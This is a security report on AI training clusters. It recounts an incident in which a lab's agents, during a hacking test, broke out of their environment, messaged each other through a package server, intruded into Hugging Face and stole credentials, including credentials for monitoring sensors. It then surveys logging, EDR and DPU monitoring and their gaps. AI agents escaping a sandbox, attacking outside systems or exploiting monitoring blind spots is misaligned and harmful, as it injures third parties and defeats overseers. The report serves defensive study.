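| July 19 | An alert at 12:03 p.m. reports unusual identity-related calls. Responders begin stopping the tests at 5:37 p.m. | Investigation continues |
| July 20 | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. | Hugging Face confirms that it has already replaced two of them. |
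| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. | |

#### Hugging Face's weekend

The attack began on July 9, but the first two days took place largely outside Hugging Face, on a container that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. Hugging Face could reconstruct this stage only because it later recovered the agents' logs from that container. A fairer starting point for judging its monitoring is 4:38 a.m. on July 11, when one of its own machines first exposed credentials. The agents remained active for another 57 and a half hours.

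Saturday, July 11, was the busiest day, with 7,677 of the recovered actions (44%), according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to having administrative access across several clusters. A team that looked at the alerts on Monday morning, July 13, was therefore dealing with a very different intrusion from the one that had begun on Saturday.

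The accounts differ on what went wrong. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its system, which uses language models to sort alerts, flagged the compromise by correlating several signals. According to noze, several tools produced signals, but nothing connected them while the attack was under way. Breached.company (2026) reports that the tools connected the signals but did not rate the result as severe.

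The last version fits best because Hugging Face then changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Faster paging would not have helped if the tools had recorded nothing.

#### OpenAI's early alerts

OpenAI had its first good chance to stop the agents on June 27, two weeks before they entered Hugging Face. Its responders connected the scanning to ExploitGym that day and saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. They were right about the source of the scanning, but knowing it came from a hacking test made it easy to explain behavior that would otherwise have looked like an attack. Because a model is expected to hack during such a test, analysts have to check whether it is attacking only its assigned targets.

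The July 5 response was more forceful. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked credentials, closed the flaw and reported it to the manufacturer. But it treated the incident mainly as a compromised server, and its incident response leaders did not realize how significant the messages between agents were. The rebuilt server came online on July 6 and the tests resumed the next day. Shortly after midnight on July 8, agents reached the internet by another route.

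OpenAI's next alert came eleven and a half days later. It concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI had not detected the outgoing attack.

The agents also moved faster than the response. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests, they gained full control of a server and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, and an intruder might use those credentials to interfere with the monitoring.

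#### How the companies made the connection

Hugging Face knew what the attacker had done but not who it was. OpenAI had records of the agents' activity but didn't know they had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data.

The companies discovered the connection almost by accident. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its internal investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs this exchange from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside storage account that the agents used. If it had found these by July 17 and the companies had shared their findings then,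 they might have made the connection three days sooner.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, wrote that if OpenAI was unaware of what its agents were doing, its ability to monitor them was in doubt. OpenAI's later report supports this criticism but shifts the emphasis to human judgment. Monitoring produced useful alerts on June 27 and July 5, but people decided it was safe to continue. More sensors would not have corrected that decision, although they might have shortened the gap in alerts from July 8 to July 19.

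OpenAI has since begun extending a monitoring system, which examines models' written reasoning and actions, to all workloads in which a model can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas on June 27 the test continued by default.

OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That would be at least nine days before the July 19 alert. This is OpenAI's own estimate and concerns an attack it had already studied, so it is weaker evidence than a test on an unfamiliar attack would be.

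The public account of how OpenAI handled the alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 rests mainly on the company's own report. OpenAI commissioned an analysis from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research but asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but none of those alerts.

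Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which its agents had left a test environment and broken into outside systems. Three is a minimum, because a company can find only the cases it has recorded and searches for.

### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

None of these cases involved a publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. Ding took documents, and Hacktron's researchers stopped once they had proved they could access code. OpenAI's agents gained administrative control of a cluster in its research environment, but OpenAI's report describes the theft of credentials, code and test data, not of weights. In response, OpenAI moved the research model's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. On July 29, it still found another checkpoint from the same model family in use, six days after it had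 reported shutting them all down.

Weights have leaked without an intrusion. In March 2023, someone publicly posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which Meta had been giving to approved researchers.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. In 2023, a hacker entered a forum for OpenAI employees and obtained company secrets. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*, and outsiders learned of the breach from The New York Times the following year.

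## Logs and telemetry: what each layer of a cluster can record

An investigator can reconstruct an intrusion only from what the cluster recorded at the time. These records, called telemetry, are mainly logs and metrics. A log entry describes one event, such as a login, and a metric is a number measured at intervals, such as a GPU's temperature.

Operators gather most telemetry to find faults, so they want to know the state of each machine, such as its temperature, its power draw and whether it still responds. A security team wants to know which account did what, to which file, from which machine, and when. Some records serve both purposes. A center can use a scheduler's list of jobs to charge departments for computing time, and an analyst can use the same list to see who was using a node at 3 a.m. But a center can have years of detailed fault telemetry and still be unable to find out who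 read a particular file.

### What centers already collect

*INSIGHT-HPC* (Kadel, Li and Chen, 2026), a study of fault detection, illustrates what data a well-monitored center has. It used 79 days of data from a university cluster with 118 compute nodes, which ran 13,266 jobs over that period. The study combined readings from the servers' management controllers, Slurm job records and measurements from the racks' power supplies into one table, with one row per node per minute. Its detection system then looked for readings that the running job did not explain.

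In one test, the researchers injected an extra 130 watts of power draw on an idle node for four hours, and the system raised its most serious alert for exactly that period. A cryptocurrency miner running outside the scheduler might leave a similar trace. A miner that an intruder submitted as an ordinary job would be harder to notice, because the system treats a rise in power as normal when a job explains it. For example, it correctly ignored a rise from 690 to 915 watts on a GPU node when a job started.

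At its main setting, the system found about 80% of the test faults, and 91% of its alerts were correct. These figures are of little use to a SOC, because all 169 test events were equipment failures or imitations of them. The 118 nodes also exclude the cluster's three login nodes, where an intruder would probably enter, and its nine storage nodes, which hold the files.

*When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) examines GPU failures at GWDG, a computing center in Göttingen, Germany. The staff's catalog listed 69 GPU incidents, but the researchers had complete telemetry for only 15. They focused on cases where a GPU suddenly loses its connection to the server. Temperature and power often looked normal until the readings disappeared. On one node in June 2025, the readings disappeared many hours before a routine health check caught the problem.

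Missing data can therefore be the best sign of trouble, including intrusions. An intruder who switches off a monitoring program leaves the same kind of gap as a broken GPU, so an analyst cannot tell from the gap alone which it was. The readings in the Göttingen data were also ten minutes apart. A node with a 400-gigabit connection can read a terabyte in 20 seconds, so a large read can start and finish between two readings.

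### Logins and jobs

The SSH server on a login node records the account, time and source address of each login, and whether the user gave a password or a key. For a key, it normally adds a fingerprint, a short code that identifies the key. If a key is stolen, an analyst can search the logs of every machine for its fingerprint. The log does not contain the commands the user types after logging in. It also can't be trusted if the SSH server itself is compromised, and the Kobalos malware was usually hidden in that program.

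Slurm keeps an accounting record of each job. SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, lists the available fields in its manual page for the accounting command, *sacct*. They include the user, the nodes, the start and end times, the command that submitted the job and the amount of data its tasks read and wrote. The record has no fields for the files a job opened or the network addresses it contacted, so a job that read a terabyte of training data can look the same as one that read a terabyte of weights. The command also prints a zero when the operating system supplied incomplete data, so a zero may mean either that the job read nothing or that its reads weren't fully measured.

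On a cluster that uses Kubernetes, requests to start, change or inspect a job go through a central server. The server can log who made each request, when they made it and what it concerned, and can optionally include the contents of the request and response. Kubernetes' *Auditing* states that the server logs no events until administrators supply a policy file. Even the fullest policy covers only requests to this server, so the log could show that someone opened a command line inside a running container, but not what they typed there.

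### Programs and files

The Linux audit system writes an entry whenever a program makes a system call (a request to the kernel) that matches a rule set by the administrators. Typical rules cover program starts and the opening of sensitive files. Each entry has a field for the user's login identity, which stays the same when the user switches to root and so helps establish who ran a command as root. Jobs often lack this identity because the scheduler starts them without anyone logging in to the node. Endpoint detection software collects similar records in more detail.

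File system records are the most direct evidence of who opened a checkpoint. Lustre keeps these records in a changelog, a numbered list of events such as the creation, renaming or deletion of a file. Each entry includes the time, a user ID, the node's network address and a file identifier. The Lustre (2017) operations manual shows that changelogs leave out file openings and refused attempts to open a file unless administrators turn on recording for them. With the default settings, a center would know who deleted a checkpoint but not who opened one to copy it.

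Lustre also doesn't log every file open. When a user opens a file for reading, Lustre adds one entry, and it adds no more for that user and file until the user closes it. This prevents a job with thousands of processes from flooding the log. But while a researcher's job has a file open, an intruder using her account on another node could apparently open the same file without adding an entry. Administrators can also exempt whole groups of nodes from logging. The manual suggests doing this for backup machines, which read almost everything and would be useful to an intruder.

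Sebastien (2021) explained on a Lustre mailing list that the choice of which events to log applies to a whole metadata target, the storage that holds file names and properties. To turn on full logging for only its checkpoint directory, a center would need to give the checkpoints their own target. Google Cloud's *Lustre commands* lists the command for reading changelogs as unsupported on Google's managed Lustre service.

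Lustre changelogs do not record how many bytes a program read. Job statistics, a separate Lustre feature, count the bytes each job reads and writes but do not include file names. Both features are off by default.

IBM Storage Scale, another parallel file system, can log every access to the files it monitors, even by root working directly on a node, according to IBM's *Introduction to file audit logging*. The fields listed in IBM's *JSON attributes in file audit logging* include the path, user, process and node, and the file's size when a program closes it. An analyst could tell that someone opened a two-terabyte checkpoint but not how much of it the program read. Some other systems do record this, and Dell's *List of Isilon Audit Payload Values* includes the number of bytes read between opening and closing a file.

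Administrators should also test whether these records arrive. IBM's *File Audit Logging Unable to Log Events from Non-File System Manager Nodes* describes a defect that caused the log to record events only from the file system's manager nodes. Opening a test file on each kind of node and checking the log for the entry would have revealed it.

Object storage can provide better evidence of copying, because the access log for a service such as Amazon S3 can record the account, object name, requester's address and bytes sent for every request. The customer normally has to turn on logging of individual reads. S3's basic access logs can arrive hours late, and Amazon does not guarantee that they are complete. Programs also fetch large objects in pieces, so downloading one terabyte 100 megabytes at a time produces 10,000 entries.

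### Networks and hardware

A flow record summarizes a network connection: the addresses and ports at each end, the start and end times, and the number of packets and bytes. Routers and switches can produce flow records with little processing because they do not need to examine the contents. Zeek, an open-source network monitor, examines a copy of the traffic, so it does not slow the transfer. It logs each connection and adds details of the protocols it recognizes, often including the name of the website at the other end of an encrypted connection. Zeek cannot read the encrypted data, so an upload of weights may look identical to an upload of a dataset of the same size if both are encrypted.

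Flow records and Zeek cover ordinary internet traffic but not RDMA transfers over InfiniBand, which can include reads of checkpoints. For RDMA, the switches mainly provide byte counts for each port, which don't identify the user, job or file.

GPU counters measure temperature, power, memory and load. An analyst can use them to guess what kind of program is running, but they do not identify the user or the files. Management controllers also record fan speeds, restarts and often logins to the controller itself. An intruder with root on a server can often send commands to its controller and may be able to erase the controller's event log. The rack's power supply measures electricity outside the server, so its readings are harder to falsify.

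### Following one checkpoint read

No single log covers the whole path from a person to a stolen file, even when administrators have turned on all the optional logs. If someone uses a researcher's account to copy a one-terabyte checkpoint out of a cluster, the SIEM has to trace the theft by joining records, matching entries from different logs that share a value such as an account, a node or a time.

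| Time | Source | Entry | Link to the previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | SSH log | Account "mchen" logs in from an outside address | None |
| 14:06:30 | Slurm accounting | Job 48213, submitted by "mchen", starts on node 417 | Account |
| 14:07:02 | Lustre changelog | User 5012 opens a checkpoint from node 417 | Node, time, and a list matching user IDs to accounts |
| 14:19:00 | Lustre job statistics | Job 48213 has read 1 terabyte | Job number |
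| 14:20–14:34 | Flow record | Node 417 sends 1 terabyte to the cluster's proxy | Node, time and size |
| 14:20–14:34 | Proxy log | The proxy sends 1 terabyte to an outside storage service | Proxy connection, time and size |

The weakest step is linking the file read to the network transfer. It relies on one node having read and then sent the same amount of data. The flow record does not identify that data as the checkpoint, and compression would have changed its size.

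Slurm may use the same job number for several runs, for instance after it restarts a job or when the numbers reach their maximum and start again. In the SchedMD support ticket *Node used for job not reflected in sacct*, an engineer restarted a job that had been running on node 10, and it moved to node 11. The accounting command, `sacct`, then listed only node 11, so an analyst relying on it would have concluded that the job had never used node 10. An extra option shows every run, and the submission time or a separate identifier, the SLUID, distinguishes runs that share a number.

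The job number in Lustre's statistics is weaker evidence because Lustre copies it from an environment variable, which a user can change. If an intruder's process carries another job's number, Lustre adds the terabyte to that job.

Small clock errors matter when jobs follow one another closely. Suppose another researcher's job left node 417 at 14:06:25, five seconds before job 48213 started. If the file system's clock is 40 seconds slow, the changelog records the file as opened at 14:06:22, while the earlier job was still running, and the join attributes the access to the wrong researcher. Kadel and colleagues could match records by the minute because the faults they simulated lasted for an hour or more. An investigation of file access needs synchronized clocks and times recorded to the second or better.

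If a whole team runs its jobs under one account, the chain of records identifies only the team, and the analyst needs other evidence to find the person. Someone with root on a node can also act under any user ID there, so the node's address in a file record is usually more reliable than the user ID. Even when the user ID is accurate, the analyst has to match it to a name, because Slurm's accounting records identify users by name and Lustre's records identify them by number. The center therefore has to keep a dated list of which number belonged to whom.

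### How much data the logs produce

The estimate below is for a training cluster of 4,000 nodes with eight GPUs each. Two of its figures come from published sources. Buisson (2017), in *Lustre Audit with Changelogs*, found that reading 10,000 files added 20,000 entries to the changelog, one for each open and one for each close, and recommended allowing 125 bytes per entry. In an example from Kubernetes, a server receives 100 requests a second and logs each at two stages, producing about 200 events a second. The other figures are assumptions, and the volumes are before compression.

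| Source | Assumed rate and size | Records per day | Volume per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins and jobs | 15,000 a day; 2 kilobytes each | 15,000 | 0.03 GB |
| Kubernetes requests | 200 events a second; 2 kilobytes each | 17 million | 35 GB |
| Flow records | One connection per node per second; 150 bytes each | 346 million | 52 GB |
| GPU metrics | 20 readings per GPU every ten seconds; 16 bytes each | 5.5 billion | 88 GB |
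| File openings and closings | Two files per node per second; 125 bytes per entry | 1.4 billion | 173 GB |
| Program starts | One per node per second; 1 kilobyte each | 346 million | 346 GB |

The total is about 0.7 terabytes a day, which is less than one large checkpoint. A year of logs would take up about 250 terabytes, a small addition to a cluster that stores petabytes. The estimate depends on how researchers store their data. If each node opened 50 small image files a second instead of two larger files, the file records alone would grow to 4.3 terabytes a day.

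Writing the records fast enough may be harder than storing them. In Buisson's tests, 32 machines saturated the metadata server, and the changelog became the bottleneck. He suggested moving the changelog to a separate device or into memory for workloads that handle many files. Storage has become faster since 2017, but the cluster in this example has 125 times as many machines. Searching billions of records is expensive, so a SOC may keep recent ones in the SIEM and move older ones to cheaper storage.

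### Sampling and retention

Sampling reduces the volume by keeping only some of the data. A router might examine one packet in every 1,000 and multiply its counts by 1,000 to estimate the total. A terabyte sent in 1,500-byte packets consists of about 667 million packets. The router would examine some 667,000 of them, enough to estimate the size of the transfer to within a fraction of a percent. A 100-kilobyte document takes only 67 packets, and the chance that the router examines any of them is about 6.5%. Sampling is therefore adequate for noticing a theft of weights but could miss most of the documents in a case like Linwei Ding's.

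File systems can also reduce their logs by omitting repeated operations. HPE's *Common Features of Audit Logs for File System, Table, and Stream Operations* describes a setting that logs repeated reads of a file by the same user and machine only once in a given interval. The log still shows that the user read the file, but not how many times.

Retention, the time a center keeps its records, limits how far back an investigation can go. Google found Ding's earlier uploads by searching network records that went back about 19 months. If Google had deleted those records after 90 days, it would have found only the most recent activity. Some of the most useful records need relatively little storage. In the example above, login and job records take up only 11 gigabytes a year and flow records about 19 terabytes, so a center could keep all of these for several years and delete records of program starts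 much sooner.

A collector also has to copy short-lived data before it is deleted. By default, Lustre discards a job's statistics after the job has been inactive for ten minutes. A system that collected them hourly would miss many short jobs, such as a quick copy of a checkpoint.

### Protecting the records from intruders

An intruder with administrator rights can alter logs on the machines they control, as happened in the European break-ins of 2020. IBM Storage Scale offers some protection because, according to IBM, the file system only adds to the current log and makes finished logs unchangeable for the retention period. However, the logs remain on the system they describe, and the command that manages audit logging can also turn it off, according to IBM's *mmaudit command*. An intruder with root could therefore stop new records even if the old ones survived.

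A center can better protect its records by sending them within seconds to a separate store with different administrators. The cluster's credentials should allow it to add records but not to read, change or delete them. The store should also block deletions, even by its own administrators, until the retention period ends. Like the one-way link in RAND's SL4, this setup protects records already sent but not future ones.

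Some records may never reach the store. Kubernetes can hold events for up to 30 seconds before sending them to an outside service, and it drops events if its buffer fills. Slurm queues accounting records while the database is unavailable, but starts dropping them if the outage lasts too long. Kubernetes has a strict mode in which a request fails if the server cannot log its arrival. On a training cluster, a logging fault could then block new jobs, so administrators have a strong reason to accept losing some records.

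The security team needs alerts for missing records as well as suspicious ones. Lustre numbers its changelog entries, so a jump in the numbers reveals a gap. Kubernetes counts the events it fails to export. If a node stops sending anything, someone should check who was using it at the time, even though the cause may be a broken GPU.

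## Endpoint detection on bare-metal GPU nodes

The Linux audit system can record that a program opened a checkpoint, but it does not stop the program. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records what programs do on a machine, flags suspicious behavior and can stop it. Companies routinely install it on laptops and servers. The usual argument against installing it on GPU nodes is that it would slow training too much.

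### What EDR does

An endpoint detection and response (EDR) system consists of a monitoring program on each machine, called the agent, and a central server that analyzes the data the agents send. The agent is ordinary software, not an AI agent. NIAP is a US government program that sets requirements for security products. Its *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection And Response (EDR)* (2026) lists the minimum data an EDR system must collect, including logins, program starts, the libraries that programs load and the names of files they create. The system must also let analysts end a running program and quarantine a machine or a malicious file.

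This minimum omits the files that programs read and the network connections they open. A product could meet it by recording that someone started a copying program, but not which checkpoint the program read. Many products collect more, but a buyer for an AI cluster has to check whether a given product does.

Antivirus software mainly relies on signature detection. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and copies a checkpoint with the system's own tools brings no malicious file to match. EDR monitors what programs do after they start, so it might flag the copying. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021) told US agencies to adopt EDR faster, partly because it helps against malware that keeps changing its form. Some products, including Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint, combine antivirus and EDR.

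Performance monitoring can use the same techniques as EDR. Darzi, Pareja and Bharadwaj (2025), in *Host-Side Telemetry for Performance Diagnosis in Cloud and HPC GPU Infrastructure*, combined records of processor scheduling, disk activity and network traffic to find out why GPUs slowed down.

### How an agent detects an action and responds

On Linux, programs must use system calls, which are requests to the kernel, to start other programs, open files or make ordinary network connections. An agent attaches small pieces of code called hooks to some of these calls, and each hook runs whenever a program makes that call.

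The hooks can enter the kernel through a kernel module or through eBPF. A kernel module becomes part of the kernel and has unlimited privileges, so a bug in it can crash the node. eBPF is a Linux facility that runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe, for instance that they cannot loop forever. *Kernel Events*, part of the manual for the open-source monitoring tool Falco, states that Falco's kernel module needs full privileges, while its newer eBPF version can run with four specific ones. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compared several ways of recording kernel activity and found that only eBPF was fully satisfactory in efficiency, visibility and safety.

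Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) built AEGIS, an experimental eBPF monitor for watching AI agents on research clusters, and describe it in *Attestation is All You Need*. When a program tries to open a checkpoint, a hook passes the file's path from the system call to a buffer, and a collector outside the kernel reads it. Hooks on two other calls report the name of each program that starts and the destination of each network connection.

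Once a second, the collector signs these records and sends them to a central server, which compares them with a profile of the files, destinations, tools and data volumes that the job is allowed to use. If the job breaks its profile, the server uses Slurm to slow the job, remove its access to files, suspend it, or end it and revoke the credentials, depending on the severity. Most commercial products have no per-job profile and instead look for suspicious sequences of events, such as a web server starting a shell.

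In tests, AEGIS typically detected an attack in half a second. A node with a 400-gigabit-per-second connection can read 25 gigabytes in that time, or 2.5% of a one-terabyte checkpoint. If Slurm then stopped the job immediately, the attacker would have only a small part of the weights.

An agent can also refuse an action before it happens. Linux has built-in security hooks for this, and *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains how eBPF programs attach to them. The decision has to be quick because the program requesting the action waits for it. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) measured 240 to 295 nanoseconds for a simple check when a program opens a file. *eBPF-PATROL* (2025), which describes an agent that passes information to a program outside the kernel, reports an average of 23 microseconds, roughly 80 to 100 times as long. Both delays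 are short, but a mistaken refusal could crash a training job on thousands of GPUs, so an operator may prefer an agent that only reports.

### Whether agents slow training too much

The argument against running agents on GPU nodes is that agents take processor time, and the nodes in a synchronized job wait for the slowest one, so a small delay on one node can hold up thousands of others.

#### How much processor time agents take

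How much processor time an agent takes depends heavily on what it hooks. Darzi and colleagues found that their system used 1.21% of processor time on a node with four A100 GPUs when it took 100 samples a second. *eBPF-PATROL* reports an average slowdown of less than 2.5%. In *Waiting at the front door* (2026), a tool that hooked a few network functions used about 0.75% of processor time, while another that hooked every function handling packets used more than 25%.

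Li and colleagues tested their hooks on programs that only repeated one system call. The hooks made opening files 24% slower, reading 28% slower and connecting to the network 4% slower. These are worst cases, because a real program spends most of its time on other work. In simulations of whole jobs, the overhead was 0.33% for jobs that mainly compute and 3.87% for jobs that mainly read and write. Training is usually closer to the compute-heavy jobs, except while it loads data or saves a checkpoint.

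The hooks themselves should slow a training job very little. If a node opens 50 files a second and each check takes 295 nanoseconds, the checks take 15 microseconds of every second, or 0.0015%. The work outside the kernel can take much more processor time, because the agent has to process records, match them against rules and sometimes scan files. Red Hat's *High CPU Load concerning sedispatch/auditd on Splunk Server with Microsoft Defender* describes a server where two programs that handle audit records had used about 17,000 minutes of processor time, while the main Splunk process, which the server was there to run, had used about 9,000. Microsoft has since replaced the audit system with eBPF as the source of Defender's records, and says this reduces the load.

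#### Why one slow node matters

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, confirms that one slow node can delay a whole run because the nodes synchronize at every step. It cites a study of larger clusters in which 59% of jobs using 512 to 1,024 GPUs were affected by components that had slowed down without failing. These jobs took about 35% longer on average.

An agent can cause such delays without using the GPUs. *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs* (2025) examined 350 training jobs and found that the main causes of slow nodes were processor and network use, not GPU computation. *Guard* (2026) found that correcting the processor settings alone could speed up training by up to 15%.

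Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of delaying each node at each step, and the job runs on 4,000 nodes. The chance that at least one node is late is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

so about a third of all steps are late. If a step takes five seconds, 10,000 steps take about 14 hours. An agent that interrupts each node once every 14 hours, perhaps to update its rules, is enough to produce this result.

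The cost depends on how long each interruption lasts. At 50 milliseconds, the run becomes 0.33% longer, which would add about $660,000 to the computing cost of a $200 million run. At one second, it becomes 6.6% longer, adding about $13 million. On a single node, one second every 14 hours is an overhead of 0.002%, so a test on one node would show almost no slowdown from the agent.

This calculation assumes that the agents interrupt the nodes at unrelated times. If every agent did its updates in the same second, all the nodes would wait together and only one step in 10,000 would be late. An operator can schedule the updates this way, or run them while the job is paused for another reason. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a similar remedy. The operating system was interrupting training at random moments to reclaim memory left over from earlier jobs, so the researchers cleared that memory before each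 job started. An operator can also confine the agent to processor cores that the job does not use, although the hooks still take time from the job.

#### What the measurements leave out

Both premises are true, but they justify excluding only some agents. An agent that scans files or updates itself at random times could greatly reduce performance on a large cluster, while one with a few eBPF hooks, reserved processor cores and coordinated updates would probably reduce it by well under 1%.

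None of these studies tested that estimate directly, because none measured a security agent during a synchronized job on thousands of nodes. Darzi and colleagues used one node and built their system to diagnose slowdowns, not to detect intruders. Li and colleagues obtained their whole-job figures from simulation. The figures from *Waiting at the front door* count only the eBPF programs and leave out the work some tools do outside the kernel.

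Averages also hide rare failures. In June 2024, Microsoft fixed a memory leak in Defender's eBPF code that had left servers running some older kernels unusable. A fault like this on one node could stop an entire synchronized job.

A developer can test whether the agent slows a job by running the same job on the whole cluster with and without it, then comparing the slowest steps. A short test on one node could easily miss an interruption that occurs once every 14 hours on each node, but across 4,000 nodes about two would occur every 30 seconds. Other causes of delay complicate the comparison, but *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) offers a way to measure them. It uses records of a job's operations to simulate how long the job would have taken if no operation had been slow.

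### What an agent on the node misses

RDMA transfers bypass the kernel, so hooks on system calls miss them. *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026) describes a form of RDMA in which one machine reads directly from another machine's memory. The second machine's processor takes no part, so an agent there has nothing to record. An agent can detect a program setting up RDMA, but training jobs do this routinely.

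Opening a checkpoint usually requires a system call, even if the file system delivers the contents by RDMA, so the agent can record who opened the file. It may not be able to count the bytes read, because many programs map a file into memory and then read it without further system calls.

An operator could recover some of the missing information by placing hooks in the software library that GPUs use to exchange data, although an intruder's own program could avoid the library. *NCCLbpf* (2026) tested such hooks on eight GPUs. The hooks added 0.03% to the time of a large exchange, though the surrounding software added about 4% to small ones.

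Endpoint agents also cannot inspect GPU memory. An agent can record that a program started and opened the GPU, but *gpu_ext* (2025) notes that eBPF on the host cannot observe events on the GPU itself. Gould (2026), in *GPUs, the next frontier for security professionals*, cites CoffeeLoader, malware that decrypts its code on the GPU, where security software cannot see it. The agent may still detect the code's behavior when it later runs on the main processor. Gould's employer is developing endpoint detection for GPUs, so he has an interest in emphasizing this gap.

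Gould also mentions LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a GPU's local memory. One demonstration exposed about 181 megabytes of data for each query sent to a language model. The flaw did not affect NVIDIA's GPUs, but it shows that data can pass between two programs without a system call that an agent could record.

Agents that scan a node periodically can miss short-lived containers. An agent that scans once a minute has a one in three chance of catching a container that exists for 20 seconds. Hooks avoid this problem because they run when a program starts. The agent must also record which container and job the program belonged to, since an analyst cannot look this up once the container is gone. Tetragon, an open-source eBPF agent, can link events to individual Kubernetes workloads.

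The most serious weakness is that an intruder with root access can stop the agent or remove its hooks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS does not solve the problem of a malicious kernel or a fully privileged attacker. Stopping the agent at least leaves a gap in the records, but an intruder who alters the kernel may be able to keep the agent running and feed it false information. The intruder cannot change records that have already left the node, but AEGIS sends them only once a second, so the last second of records may be lost.

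An operator can monitor a virtual machine from the hypervisor, the software layer beneath the guest's operating system. A bare-metal node has no hypervisor, so independent monitoring has to run on other hardware or take place when the job is not running.

### Sensors on DPUs

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and operating system. NVIDIA's BlueField-3, for example, combines a network adapter with Arm processors and 32 gigabytes of memory. An intruder who gains root access on the server does not automatically control the DPU.

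NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes Argus, software that runs on a BlueField card and reads the server's memory directly. Argus interprets the kernel's internal tables to list processes, open files, containers and TCP connections. It issues an alert if it finds, for example, a hidden process or a command line that takes input from a remote machine. It can also flag a TCP connection that carries more data than a set limit, which could help expose a theft of model weights.

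Another alert reports programs that were not in a container's original image or have changed since. This suits containers that run finished models, because the files in those containers should stay the same. On a research cluster, a researcher who compiles new code inside a container could trigger the alert every day.

Argus scans memory at intervals, so it may miss a program that starts and finishes between scans. Its network alerts cover TCP but not RDMA. It reads the kernel's tables rather than GPU memory, and an intruder who controls the kernel may be able to alter those tables.

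The operator also has to trust the card itself. Argus runs with enough privilege to read all of the server's memory, so someone who took over the card might find model weights or passwords there. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service*, operators of bare-metal servers must also turn off the IOMMU, which limits the parts of memory that attached devices can reach, or put it in passthrough mode. Either option weakens the server's protection against other attached devices.

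NVIDIA claims that Argus detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than existing agentless products, with no effect on performance. Argus takes no processor time from the server, but reading the server's memory uses some of its bandwidth, so developers should test it on a full training job, as they would an agent.

### Checks between jobs and other alternatives

The scheduler can run a security check on each node between jobs. The check might look for leftover programs, new accounts and changes to system files, then clear the node's temporary files and GPU memory. *Guard* recommends testing nodes offline before they return to service. Its tests concern performance, but security checks could run at the same time.

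These checks do not slow a running job, and they take up little of a cluster's time when jobs are short. The university cluster that Kadel and colleagues studied ran about 168 jobs a day on 118 nodes. If each job used one node, a one-minute check after every job would take 0.1% of the available time. But a training run might last for months, and an intruder could arrive and leave before the next check. Checking nodes whenever the run restarts after a failure would shorten the time between checks.

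Another option is to install full EDR agents only on the login and management nodes. These nodes do not take part in the synchronized computation, so an agent there cannot delay each training step as one on a GPU node can. It could detect altered SSH programs like those in the Stakkato and Kobalos cases, but it could miss intruders like those in the ShadowRay campaigns, who submitted jobs to exposed clusters through Ray's own interface and did not need a login node.

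Reimaging means replacing a node's operating system and software with a clean copy. It removes ordinary malware even if nobody has detected it, but it also destroys evidence, so investigators should copy what they need from a suspicious node first. Gould warns that malware in a GPU's firmware, the software stored on the card, could survive both a restart and a new operating system. Cryptographic checks of the firmware can help. Reimaging also doesn't revoke stolen credentials, which an intruder can use to get back in.

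| Method | What it can detect | Main gaps | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDR agent on every node | Program starts, file openings and ordinary connections as they happen | RDMA transfers; GPU memory | The node's kernel |
| DPU sensor | Processes, changed programs and TCP connections present during a scan | Events between scans; RDMA transfers; GPU memory | The DPU, and accurate kernel tables on the server |
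| Checks between jobs | Leftover programs, new accounts and changed files | Anything an intruder removes before the job ends | The scheduler and the checking software |
| EDR on login and management nodes only | Suspicious logins and changes to management software | Activity on GPU nodes | The kernels of those nodes |
| Reimaging | Nothing, but it removes malware from the operating system | Firmware malware; stolen credentials | The clean copy, the server that supplies it and the node's firmware |

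The login and management nodes are the sensible place to start with full agents, because agents there add little risk to training and stolen credentials are most useful on those machines. On the GPU nodes, a few eBPF hooks that record program starts, file opens and network connections would give the SOC much of the evidence it needs to investigate a stolen checkpoint. Reimaging the GPU nodes between jobs would limit how long an intruder who evaded those hooks could stay.

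## Recognizing what a job is doing from its resource use

Endpoint agents cannot monitor activity inside a GPU, but the GPU's power draw, temperature and memory use change with the program it is running. Workload identification uses measurements like these, rather than the program or its data, to infer the kind of computation, such as training, inference (running a finished model) or cryptocurrency mining.

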